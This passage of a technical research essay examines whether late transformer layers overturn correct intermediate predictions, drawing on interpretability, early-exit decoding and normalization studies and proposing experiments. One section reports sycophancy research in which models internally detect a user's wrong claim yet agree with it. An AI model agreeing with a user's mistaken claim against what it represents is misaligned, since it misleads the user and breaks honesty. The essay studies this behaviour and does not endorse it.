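| GPT-J, 6B | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Only the 10-point gain in GPT-J is clearly larger than the noise. Removing just its late attention heads gave almost the same gain, while removing just its late MLPs gave almost none. This is probably because late heads copy labels from the earlier examples. Halawi and colleagues found heads that do this. Removing five of them closed 39 percent of the gap between the two conditions on average and barely lowered accuracy when the examples were correct.

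This is good evidence that late layers can replace a right answer with a wrong one. It gives less support to the settling explanation, because the late heads bring in the false labels no matter how early the right answer took the lead. Halawi and colleagues also compared 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters and report that overthinking doesn't seem to depend on size or instruction tuning.

To correct for models that favour one label, they counted a two-way answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its median for the dataset. Accuracy on this measure can therefore rise or fall without any change in the top token, so it doesn't count flips either.

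The character-counting study, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, makes the stronger claim that models often compute the right answer and then suppress it. Its prompts have the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the right answer is always 1, 2 or 3. The base models' accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", and Llama models spread their answers about evenly. But a linear classifier trained on the residual stream at the end of the word recovered the count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers.

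A trained classifier can find information that the model never turns into a leading token. The classifier also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information may not reach that position in usable form. High classifier accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had settled on the right count.

The evidence for suppression comes from the gap between the probabilities of the model's final answer and the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by about 8. But these averages include only prompts that the model got wrong, where the final answer must end up more probable than the right one. The gap will therefore widen whenever the model becomes more confident near the end, even if the right count was never the most probable answer at any layer. Repeating the measurement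 on prompts that Qwen got right would help, since a habit of answering "1" should then appear as support for the right answer.

An intervention in the same study provides some independent evidence. When the researchers gave one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B the activation from a correct prompt, the head moved the model away from the right count. This shows that a late component can work against the right answer, but it doesn't show how often such a component changes which token ranks first.

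The pattern was much the same in models of 2 to 3 billion and 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in base and instruct versions. The similarity across sizes is weaker evidence about capability than it may seem, because the larger models were about as weak at counting as the smaller ones.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken claim, might be another case in which late layers replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) gave 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters prompts in which the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In every model, many of the attention heads that responded most to a user's wrong claim were also among those that responded most to a false statement on its own.

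Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's rate of agreement with wrong claims from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements. The heads therefore normally reduce agreement with wrong claims, which suggests that the model detects the error even in many cases where it still agrees.

Pandey also used the logit lens on three models to track the difference between wrong and right claims across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked in the middle layers, with an excess of 127 percent. The excess was smaller in larger models and zero in Llama-3.1-70B. If the excess is relative to the difference at the output, Gemma's late layers removed more than half of the mid-layer difference and Llama's removed none.

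On that reading, the largest model showed the least sign of a late override, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis about stronger models predicts. It still agreed with 39 percent of wrong claims, so a model can be sycophantic without first building up a larger signal in the middle layers. But three models from different developers are too few to establish a trend with size, and an average difference between prompts doesn't measure how many predictions flipped.

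Pandey cites Wang and colleagues, who earlier found that the user's opinion triggered a late override in seven models of about 7 billion parameters. Those results and the one for Llama-3.1-70B could both be right if larger models spread the same process over more layers, making a change harder to locate at any particular depth. Counting flips on the same prompts in several sizes of one model family would test this.

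### Answering from an earlier layer

If late layers often spoil good answers, stopping before them should improve accuracy. In *Deeper is Not Always Better*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) propose three phases, "guess, refine, perturb", in which early layers form rough guesses, middle layers refine them, and the final layers can then push the prediction towards generic words or words that post-training favours.

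Zhang and colleagues' method, Confident Decoding, chooses a layer separately for each token. It searches backwards from the final layer for a nearby layer where the prediction is most concentrated, as measured by entropy. Suppose the last four layers have entropies of 1.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1. A simple search of this kind would step back from the final layer to the one with entropy 0.7, stop because the layer before it has higher entropy, and take the token from the 0.7 layer. The method requires no training, and they report that it slows generation by less than 2 percent.

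The announcement of *Deeper is Not Always Better* claims gains of 6.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 9.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and up to 22.4 percent on one difficulty level of Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the developers' own headline figures. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) makes a similar proposal for factual errors, which it attributes mainly to the deeper layers. It skips the layers most likely to cause them.

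A gain from an earlier layer is weaker evidence against the late layers than the word "perturb" suggests. Suppose layer 28 is right on 60 of 100 one-token questions and the final layer on 64, with 52 questions that both get right. The late layers then change 8 answers from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. A method that chose the right answer whenever either layer had it would get 72 right, a gain of 8 points over the final layer. This gain proves that the late layers change some right answers to wrong ones. But in this example they also raise accuracy by 4 points overall, so removing them from every question would do harm.

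The gain could also be unrelated to flips. When a model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, a more concentrated distribution makes unlikely tokens rarer. Decoding from the layer with the lowest entropy would then resemble lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens the final distribution uniformly. To compare the methods fairly, a researcher would give the final layer the same average entropy or make both methods always choose their top token. In the second case, every token on which the methods disagree is a late flip relative to the layer the search selected. For long answers, the researcher would have to count these disagreements token by token, because one changed token can alter everything that follows it.

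Choosing the layer after seeing the scores also inflates its measured accuracy. If eight layers each had a true accuracy of 60 percent and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 67 percent on a test of 100 questions. Real layers make many of the same errors, so the bias would be smaller. Confident Decoding mostly avoids this bias because its search doesn't use the correct answers, and Halawi and colleagues limited it by using the same cut-off for every dataset.

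Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on how much their search can lose compared with the best possible layer. The bound assumes that disturbance from post-training dominates the late layers, so it can't be evidence that this happens. If their account is right, it supports post-training as the cause of these flips and doesn't require stronger models to settle earlier.

*The Alignment Paradox* provides some evidence against the idea that confident errors are right answers that later layers overturned. It tested 24 versions of a method that subtracts a multiple of an earlier layer's logits from the final ones, using 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. One version for Mistral-7B fixed 3 errors and broke 6 correct answers. Among the versions that kept at least 97 percent of the correct answers, the best had a net gain of only 2 to 4 answers. The paper's explanation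 is that the middle layers hold no concentrated version of the right answer on obscure facts. If so, the late layers had no right answer to overturn on these questions.

The result doesn't directly contradict Confident Decoding, though. Subtracting an earlier layer amplifies what the late layers added, while Confident Decoding discards it. The two studies also used different kinds of question, and a model may be more likely to reach a right intermediate answer in a reasoning problem than on an obscure fact. The scoring does carry over, since it counts the right answers that a method makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it corrects.

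### Separating the two directions

Accuracy at the reference layer and at the output determines only the difference between the two kinds of flip:

$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{reference accuracy} = (\text{wrong to right}) - (\text{right to wrong}).$$

A researcher should therefore separately count flips from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another, and divide each count by the number of items that could flip that way. Suppose that in each of two models, the late layers flip 5 percent of right answers to wrong and 30 percent of wrong answers to right. If the weaker model is right on 40 of 100 items at the reference layer, 2 of its answers will flip to wrong and 18 to right. If the stronger model is right on 80, 4 will flip to wrong and 6 to right. The stronger model loses twice as many right answers only because it had twice as many at the reference layer.

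If the optimistic form of the settling hypothesis is right, stronger models should change more settled answers from wrong to right. More changes from right to wrong would suggest interference from something else in the prompt, as with the false examples, or from post-training.

### Holding the settling rate fixed

The equation for $F$ also separates the effect of settling more answers from the effect of overturning settled answers more often. Suppose the weaker model is the one in the table above, with a flip rate of 46 percent. The stronger model again settles 80 percent of its answers and replaces 70 percent of unsettled leaders, but it overturns 45 percent of settled answers. Its flip rate is 50 percent, 4 points higher than the weaker model's. If it settled only 40 percent of its answers, as the weaker model does, its flip rate would be 60 percent. Settling more answers therefore lowers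 the stronger model's flip rate by 10 points, while overturning settled answers more often raises it by 14.

This calculation assumes that the newly settled answers are as secure as the others, which may be false if models settle first on easy questions. The researcher can avoid this assumption by comparing how often the two models flip on only the questions where the stronger model has settled by the reference layer and the weaker one hasn't. Earlier settling adds flips only if the stronger model flips more often than the weaker one on these questions. If it flips less often, earlier settling is reducing the flip rate, whatever the totals are.

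Like the reference layer, the number of layers an answer must stay first to count as settled should be a fraction of the model's depth. Repeating the count with a shorter and a longer requirement is also worthwhile. Default answers need to be handled separately, since Qwen's "1" might rank first for many layers before the model has processed the word. One way to exclude them is to count an answer as settled only if a different question with the same options puts a different answer first.

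### Weakening the late writes on settled items

A researcher can apply Deng's test of weakening the late layers to settled and unsettled answers separately. They would label each prompt as settled or unsettled using only the layers up to the reference, then reduce what the later layers write and see which final answers change back to the answer that led earlier.

The multipliers should be above 0, such as 0.75 and 0.5, because a multiplier of 0 would remove the later writes entirely and restore every earlier leader. Each settled answer should be paired with an unsettled one that has a similar margin at the reference layer, after adjusting for the model's logit scale. If the same reduction restores both kinds equally often, knowing how many layers an answer has led for doesn't improve on the prediction from its margin, so settling has no separate role.

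If settled answers do behave differently, reducing the attention writes and the MLP writes in turn can help show why, as it did in GPT-J. Each restored answer should also be counted as a gain if it is right and a loss if it is wrong. If weakening the late writes on the stronger model's settled answers mostly restores wrong answers, the late layers were correcting provisional answers, as the explanation requires. If it mostly restores right answers, the extra overturns are errors, and earlier settling can't explain why the stronger model is more accurate.

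## Testing whether training that uses every layer explains the flips

The training explanation is right only if the late layers of stronger models write more relative to the residual stream, and the extra writing favours rival predictions. Most of the evidence about how much layers write comes from research on the opposite problem, that many deep layers do very little.

### Why deep layers can end up doing little

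In most current models, each attention block and MLP normalizes its own copy of the stream before using it (pre-layer normalization). *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that writes therefore have the same expected length at every depth at the start of training. Nothing normalizes the stream itself until the output, so it lengthens as writes accumulate, and a write of fixed length changes the stream's direction less and less.

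*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through the simplest case, in which every layer writes a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so after $n$ layers the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$. After 4 layers its length is 2, and the next write turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers its length is 8, and a write of length 1 turns it by only about 7 degrees. To turn it by 27 degrees, the next layer would have to write a vector of length 4.

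Trained models do lengthen their later writes somewhat. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that they do this mainly through the learned gain in each block's normalization. Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay, a penalty most developers use, works against this because it pulls weights towards zero and so discourages large weights in late layers.

A late flip, however, depends on the sum of all the writes after the reference layer. By the same arithmetic, in a 32-layer model with the reference at layer 24, the last 8 writes together have a length of about $\sqrt{8}$ and the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{24}$, a ratio of 0.58. In a 64-layer model with the reference at layer 48, the ratio is $\sqrt{16}/\sqrt{48}$, which is also 0.58. Adding depth weakens each late layer but not the last quarter of the network as a whole, so evidence that single deep layers do little doesn't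 yet imply that late flips should be rare.

### Scaling the normalization by depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half the layers in popular models are less effective than expected, and attributes this to pre-layer normalization. Its remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of each block in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The factor is 1 in the first layer, 1/4 in layer 16 and 1/8 in layer 64.

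They tested the scaling on pairs of models with the same architecture, hyperparameters and training schedule. With the scaling, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in a model with 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 in one with a billion. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, a 17 percent drop in perplexity. The variance of the final layer's output reached about 175 under ordinary training and stayed near 25 with the scaling.

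That drop in variance makes the stream about 2.6 times shorter, so a late write of unchanged length would be 2.6 times as large relative to the stream. But the scaling also shrinks the late blocks' inputs, which tends to shrink their writes. In the simple random case, if writes shrink in proportion to their inputs, the stream has a length of 2.2 after 64 layers, and the next write has a length of 0.12 and turns the stream by 3 degrees instead of 7. So the scaling makes late layers matter more only if training then enlarges their writes enough to make up for the smaller inputs.

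This seems to have happened in the 130-million-parameter pair. In the scaled model, removing a deep layer reduced accuracy more, and the stream's direction changed more from one layer to the next. These measurements are better evidence than the theory about variance. Sun and colleagues describe the variance as growing exponentially with depth, but in their theory that is only an upper bound, and growth that fast would not make late writes negligible. If independent writes doubled the stream's squared length at every layer, each write would have to be as long as the stream it was added to.

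The benefit of LayerNorm Scaling may not last in deeper networks. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares normalization methods in networks of up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.

### Two aims with opposite effects

"Making every layer contribute" can mean training late layers to make larger updates to the residual stream or training intermediate layers to predict the output. Larger late updates make more flips possible. Training intermediate layers to predict well should make flips rarer, because their top token will more often already be the final one.

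*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of work on models that can stop partway through their layers to save computation. It first examines an older model, Llama 1 7B, as it completes a programming problem. Each token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average. For one token, the top prediction was "range" as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". This would probably count as a late flip with a reference at layer 24, but would not with one at layer 28.

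LayerSkip changes training in two ways. Layer dropout skips layers at random, never the first and most often the last. If the last layer's rate is 20 percent, a layer halfway through has a rate of about 8 percent. The early-exit loss decodes intermediate layers with the model's own output matrix and adds their errors to the total,

$$J = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \, \text{CE}(\text{decode}(h_\ell),\, y), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 1,$$

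where $y$ is the correct next token, CE is the usual prediction loss and the weights $w_\ell$ increase with depth. Under ordinary training, a model pays nothing for favouring "Seattle" at layer 24 as long as it outputs "Olympia". With the early-exit loss, it does pay.

Elhoushi and colleagues report that this training made predictions from earlier layers more accurate. Part of this gain could come from the readout, because the loss also trains the output matrix to decode intermediate states. A logit lens would then show fewer flips even if the model computed its answers at the same depth as before. Deng's fine-tuning, which penalized mid-layer margins that favored wrong answers, provides cleaner evidence because the preference for wrong answers also shrank when measured with transplanted states.

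Early-exit training can also lower the last layer's accuracy. Elhoushi and colleagues found that this happened when they applied the loss to every layer at every step, so they applied it to only some layers at a time. A developer who wanted only the best final answer would have little reason to train this way, and early-exit training is unlikely to cause *more* late flips in any case.

### Paired runs with later predictions

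Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on the other aim in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters in four ways: normally, with LayerNorm Scaling, and with two methods that add layers during training. Both of these methods start with a shallow model and repeatedly insert copies of its middle layers, four at a time, until it reaches full depth. MIDAS, the older method, copies a whole block of four, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers nearest the exact middle.

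Kapl and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each model and decoded every layer. The table shows their results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, which have 24 layers. "Primitives" are small synthetic reasoning tasks, and the last column covers one of them, which involves assigning values to variables.

| Training | Loss | Math word problems | Primitives | Where accuracy under the lens levels off |
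|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% | layer 18 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% | earlier than normal |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% | last layer |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% | last layer |

Layer 18 is 75 percent of the way through these models. In the normally trained model, the layers after that point brought no net gain in accuracy on the variable task. In the grown models, accuracy kept rising, so if each answer is one token, the late layers must have flipped at least enough answers from wrong to right to account for the gain. The grown models' top five tokens in the late layers also overlapped less with their final top five. Their attention writes were longest relative to the stream at layer 20, after the reference point. The models had almost equal loss, and these results match the training explanation's predictions.

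These measurements still don't show how many predictions flip. Late corrections and late errors could cancel out in the normally trained model's accuracy, and two layers can share the same top five tokens but rank a different one first. Growing a model also does more than change the size of its late writes, because it creates repeating blocks of four layers with similar roles, and these blocks may affect the flips by themselves.

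LayerNorm Scaling did the opposite of what Sun and colleagues intended. At both sizes, the model trained with it came close to its final predictions at an earlier layer than the normal model did, and its accuracy under the lens also peaked at an earlier layer. At 1.7 billion parameters, the method no longer improved the loss. Kapl and colleagues trained that model on 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the 7-billion-parameter comparison, so the method may mostly speed up progress early in training. However, the studies also differ in ways other than length of training.

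The scaled model scored lower than the normal one on word problems but almost 10 points higher on the primitives, despite peaking earlier. So better reasoning on at least some tasks doesn't require more work from the last layers.

### How much the late layers write

Csordás and colleagues measured the length of what each layer adds to the residual stream, relative to the length of the stream itself. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems, but also analyzed other Llama models and the Qwen 3 series. The relative length was fairly steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers, so the average for the second half understates how much those layers add.

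They also measured the cosine between each write and the stream. It was negative in much of the first half, so layers there tended to erase what was already in the stream. It turned positive around the middle, so later layers on average strengthened the existing direction. A write exactly parallel to the stream can't flip a prediction, because it multiplies every token's lead by the same factor, but a write that only has a positive cosine with the stream can. In the four-component example, where $x = (4, 1, 1, 1)$ and $u = (1, 2, -1, -1)$, a write of $(0, -1, 1.5, 1.5)$ has a cosine of 0.2 with the stream and moves $x \cdot u$ from 4 to −1, so "Olympia" overtakes "Seattle".

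Csordás and colleagues next skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half changed it much less than skipping one in the first half. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, layers in the second half had little effect, except for some at the very top. But for the token the model was about to output, late layers mattered about as much as early ones. They conclude that the second half refines the current prediction and computes little that other layers reuse.

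That conclusion could hold whether late flips are common or rare, because the effect on the output was measured as the distance between two lists of probabilities. A change from 90 and 10 percent to 60 and 40 percent is a distance of 0.42 and doesn't flip the prediction, while a change from 51 and 49 percent to 49 and 51 percent is a distance of only 0.03 and does.

### Larger and further-trained models

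If larger models used their extra layers for new kinds of computation, their late layers might change predictions that the late layers of smaller models leave unchanged. Csordás and colleagues tested whether larger models use their extra layers this way by fitting linear maps that predict the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B from that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar computation over more layers, which by itself gives no reason to expect a higher flip rate at the same relative depth.

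*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares model sizes more directly. It defines effective depth in three ways, as the point where: (1) the writes turn from erasing the stream to strengthening it, (2) the logit lens's distance from the final distribution falls below half its maximum, or (3) the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five exceeds 0.3. The table gives each as a fraction of total depth for the Qwen2.5 instruct models on GSM8K.

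| Model | Layers | Writes turn to strengthening | Distance halves | Overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio is stable, though they acknowledge that the two logit-lens measures rise mildly with model size. That rise is consistent with Deng's finding that larger Qwen2.5 models settle later. But almost all of it occurs between 1.5B and 7B, and Hu and colleagues describe these measures as somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the distance measure gives layer 20 on one dataset, layer 24 on another and layer 1 on GSM8K.

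A top-five overlap that stays low until 95 percent of the depth doesn't necessarily mean that nearly every prediction flips late. If the top token already matched the final one on every prompt and the other four never did, the overlap would be 0.2, still below the threshold.

Post-training made little difference to these ratios. On GSM8K, the 32B base model reached the overlap threshold at layer 59 of 64, the instruct model at layer 60, and the version with DeepSeek's R1 training at layer 58. This seems to conflict with *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, which found that R1 training delayed the final answer at 32B. But measuring the overlap of the top five tokens on ordinary mathematical text may not detect a delay that affects only the answer.

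Harder tasks didn't increase effective depth either. Hu and colleagues compared everyday sentence completion, school mathematics and competition mathematics, and Csordás and colleagues compared questions by difficulty and by number of reasoning steps. In one exploratory test, Csordás and colleagues trained small models on mathematics from scratch. Models that weren't trained to predict the question, whose text is unpredictable, used more of their layers for the answer. The test examined only four examples, but it suggests the training objective can change how much late layers do.

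### More useful layers but a smaller share

Whether deeper models "use their layers more" can depend on whether one counts layers or takes a percentage. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers that were otherwise the same. They called a layer useful if replacing it with the best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10 percent. The number of useful layers rose from 12 to 18 and perplexity improved from 13.72 to 13.47. The number of layers that failed the test rose from none to 14. (Their text puts the useful share of the 12-layer model at 0.75, which doesn't match the count of 12 in their table, but the share falls either way.)

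The deepest and best of these models had the largest number of useful layers, but they made up the smallest share of its layers. A layer that fails the test can still flip predictions, because a linear map can also lower the leading token's score.

Muhtar and colleagues' main finding may matter more for comparisons between generations of models. They report that several forms of sparsity keep the variance of the stream lower and are associated with more useful deep layers. These forms include the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, and sharing keys and values between attention heads. Developers usually adopt these designs to save computation, so newer models could have more active late layers even if no one intended this. *From Words to Amino Acids* gives this slight support. In most families of protein models, the weakness of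 late layers became clearer with size, but not in ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model.

Stronger weight decay also helped. This seems to conflict with Csordás and colleagues, who expect weight decay to stop late layers from compensating for the growing stream. Both can be right, because weight decay also limits the early writes that make the stream grow.

### The scoring method changes which layers matter

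In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score.

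Scoring a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D can miss flips. If removing a late layer makes "The" the top token but leaves B ahead of the other options, the score doesn't change, although the written answer would begin differently. Scoring written answers can exaggerate how often predictions flip. If removing a layer changes 1 percent of tokens and any change ruins the answer, a 100-token answer will fail 63 percent of the time. This may partly explain why removing certain single layers of Qwen3-8B, including the last, lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 points.

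Song and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version further trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model. The further-trained version was more accurate and slightly less sensitive to the loss of deep layers.

These studies are evidence against the premise that larger or further-trained models use their late layers more. They don't contradict the hypothesis that stronger models flip more, since none of them counted flips and late layers clearly still affect the current token. It's still unclear whether the premise holds for newer models, because the public comparisons change one design choice at a time in small models, while developers change many at once, and the claimed decline in early-exit scores is too uneven to be conclusive.

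### Why a large write need not favour a rival

Even if late writes grew, they would need to point in the right direction to cause flips. In a stream of 4,096 components, a random vector has a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, with any given direction. Suppose the stream points towards the leader with a cosine of 0.05. By the flip condition, random late writes leaning towards the rival by the typical amount would have to be about three times as long as the stream to flip the answer. Longer writes in random directions can therefore flip little more than near-ties.

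Training does give the writes a direction, but that direction often supports the token that already leads at the reference layer. When that token is correct, a late layer lowers the loss by strengthening it. Layers can also contribute by doing similar computations. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that this is probably because many similar layers average out their errors. If eight late layers each add a noisy 0.3 to the lead of "Olympia", all eight contribute and the prediction becomes more reliable, but "Olympia" was ahead before any of them ran. Such averaging would flip the prediction only on prompts where an earlier error had put the wrong token slightly ahead.

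### Measurements on existing models

The simplest test is to measure $\lVert \Delta \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$ at the reference layer in models of different strength. Here $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of the summed late writes, not their average length. Eight writes, each a fifth as long as the reference stream, add up to 1.6 times its length if they all point the same way, 0.57 times if they are independent, and zero if they cancel. The prompts should include ordinary text on which no prediction flips, because the training explanation predicts longer writes there too. If the stronger model has the same ratio but flips more predictions, the difference must lie in the direction of the writes or in the margins at the reference layer, which margin matching can check.

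To find which layers cause the flips, a researcher can take each prompt with a late flip, skip one late layer at a time, let the layers after it recompute their outputs, and record the new top token. If the token that ranked first before the flip returns to the top, the skipped layer was necessary for the flip. If some third token ranks first, the layer may just have been necessary for the model to work normally. Skipping layers on prompts without a flip shows how often skipping a layer changes the answer anyway. If training has spread the work across every layer, many layers should each have a small effect on flips, rather than one or two layers accounting for most of them.

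Training checkpoints can show whether longer writes and more flips appear together. The researcher would record the ratio, the flip rate and accuracy at several checkpoints in a single training run. If the flip rate rose while the ratio stayed flat, that would count against the explanation. A rise in both would support it only weakly, because almost everything else about the model also changes during training. The researcher would need to refit the lens at every checkpoint, since a lens trained on the finished model may decode earlier checkpoints badly.

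### Paired training runs

Showing that a training method causes the flips requires paired runs, in which two models start from the same initial weights, see the same data in the same order, and differ only in normalization or only in layer dropout. Repeating the pair with different random seeds would show how much the flip rate varies by chance. Sun and colleagues' comparison at 130 million parameters shows that small paired runs are feasible, but testing for flips on factual questions requires models that know some facts.

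The researcher must first check that the change in training lengthened the late writes. Kapl and colleagues found that LayerNorm Scaling can make late layers do less, so using it doesn't guarantee longer late writes. If the late writes are longer but the flip rate doesn't rise, the training explanation fails for that change. If the flip rate does rise, shortening the late writes to their length in the other model should remove most of the increase. If it doesn't, the change must have affected the flips in some other way, such as by altering what the middle layers predict.

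A new normalization method may also lower the loss, making the model stronger. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss separates the effect of the method from the effect of a stronger model. Each method should also use its own best learning rate, because a rate that suits only one could produce a difference unrelated to depth.

LayerSkip combines layer dropout with an early-exit loss, so telling their effects apart requires separate runs. Dropout discourages a model from relying on any one late layer, so it should reduce flips that depend on a single layer. The early-exit loss trains intermediate layers to be decodable, which dropout doesn't do, so testing the loss's effect requires transplanted states as well as a lens.

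## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts several differences between stronger and weaker models, but most of these predictions also follow from another explanation. An asterisk in the table marks a prediction shared with at least one other row in the same column.

| Explanation | Margins | Settling | Late writes relative to the stream | Flips by correctness | Readouts | Response to intervention |
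|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Smaller at the reference layer, or overcome by a larger late shift | No change* | Same length on ordinary text* | Either direction* | Agree* | Weaker late writes remove the extra flips* |
| Earlier settling | No change* | More answers settle, and late layers overturn a larger share of them | Same length on ordinary text* | Mostly wrong to right* | Agree* | At equal margins, settled and unsettled answers respond differently to weaker late writes |
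| Training that uses every layer | No change* | No change* | Longer, even on ordinary text | Either direction* | Agree* | Weaker late writes remove the extra flips* |
| Post-training | Larger at the output in instruct models | Depends on the recipe | Depends on the recipe | Either direction* | Can disagree* | Putting base layers into the instruct model removes the extra flips |
| Readout error | Differ between readouts | Differs between readouts | Same length on ordinary text* | Mostly wrong to right* | Disagree* | Transplanted states already produce the final answer |

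The confidence and training explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because weakening the late writes should remove the extra flips under either one. Only the margins and the length of the writes on ordinary text can distinguish them. The settling explanation and readout error both predict flips from wrong to right. Readout error predicts them because a lens that misreads the middle layers of an accurate model will mostly seem to show wrong answers that the model later corrects.

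Post-training can make a model's answers better or worse. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. On average, post-training made the models' answers worse at distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts, but it corrected several base models' answers about whether negated statements were true.

### Confirm that the flips are real

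The experiment should start with a pilot on one weaker and one stronger model from the same family, using items excluded from the main experiment. The researcher counts late flips with both the logit lens and the tuned lens, then transplants the reference-layer states from a sample of the flipped prompts. If the stronger model's extra flips appear only under the logit lens and the transplanted states already produce the final answer, the readout is the likely cause, and the other tests aren't needed for this family.

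The pilot should also count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It compares neighbouring layers, calls the first kind of change a fix and the second a break, and finds that fixes increased more than breaks in the later layers.

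### Choose the models

The main experiment needs model families with several sizes, public checkpoints from pretraining, and both base and instruct versions. Few families have all three. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 model releases from 17 families, up to late August 2026, and counted only 14 as open source or reproducible. The table lists the most useful options.

| Family | Sizes | Pretraining checkpoints | Post-trained versions | Main drawback |
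|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Yes | Every stage | One run per size |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Yes | Several branches from each base | Only two sizes |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | Yes | Every stage | Continues the training of older models |
| Instella-MoE | 16B | Yes | Every stage | Only one size |
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | Yes | None | Older and weaker |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | No | Instruct | No view of pretraining |

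OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best model family to start with. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and final instruct versions at all four sizes, all downloaded without access restrictions in late September and early October 2026. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used pretraining checkpoints of the three smaller sizes, and *How2Everything* (2026) used those of the 7B and 32B models. But the training recipe isn't identical across sizes, since the 1B model has its own preference data and an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

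The 32B checkpoints could also help separate the effect of capability from that of post-training. In *How2Everything*, the model scored 17.7 on a test of how-to instructions after its main pretraining, 35.5 after midtraining (a further stage on selected data) and 40.6 after post-training. Most of the improvement therefore came before post-training, with size and architecture fixed. If factual accuracy also rises during midtraining, comparing the checkpoints from before and after that stage would show whether a more accurate base model flips more predictions.

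*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family that suits the post-training test. The family includes all the intermediate checkpoints, and each base model has one version trained to reason at length before answering and another trained to answer directly. If the two versions of one base model flip at different rates, the cause must lie in their post-training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds a 70B model, though users must accept its terms before downloading it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a mixture-of-experts model with checkpoints from every major stage.

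Before comparing a base model with an instruct model, the researcher should check that the instruct model was trained from that base model. At 1.5B and 7B, Hu and colleagues compared mathematics versions of the Qwen2.5 base models with general-purpose instruct models, so those pairs differ in more than post-training. *Coopshift* (2026) notes a similar problem with InternLM2, which has two 7B models that could be mistaken for the parent of its fine-tuned version, though only one is the actual parent.

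### Fix the comparison in advance

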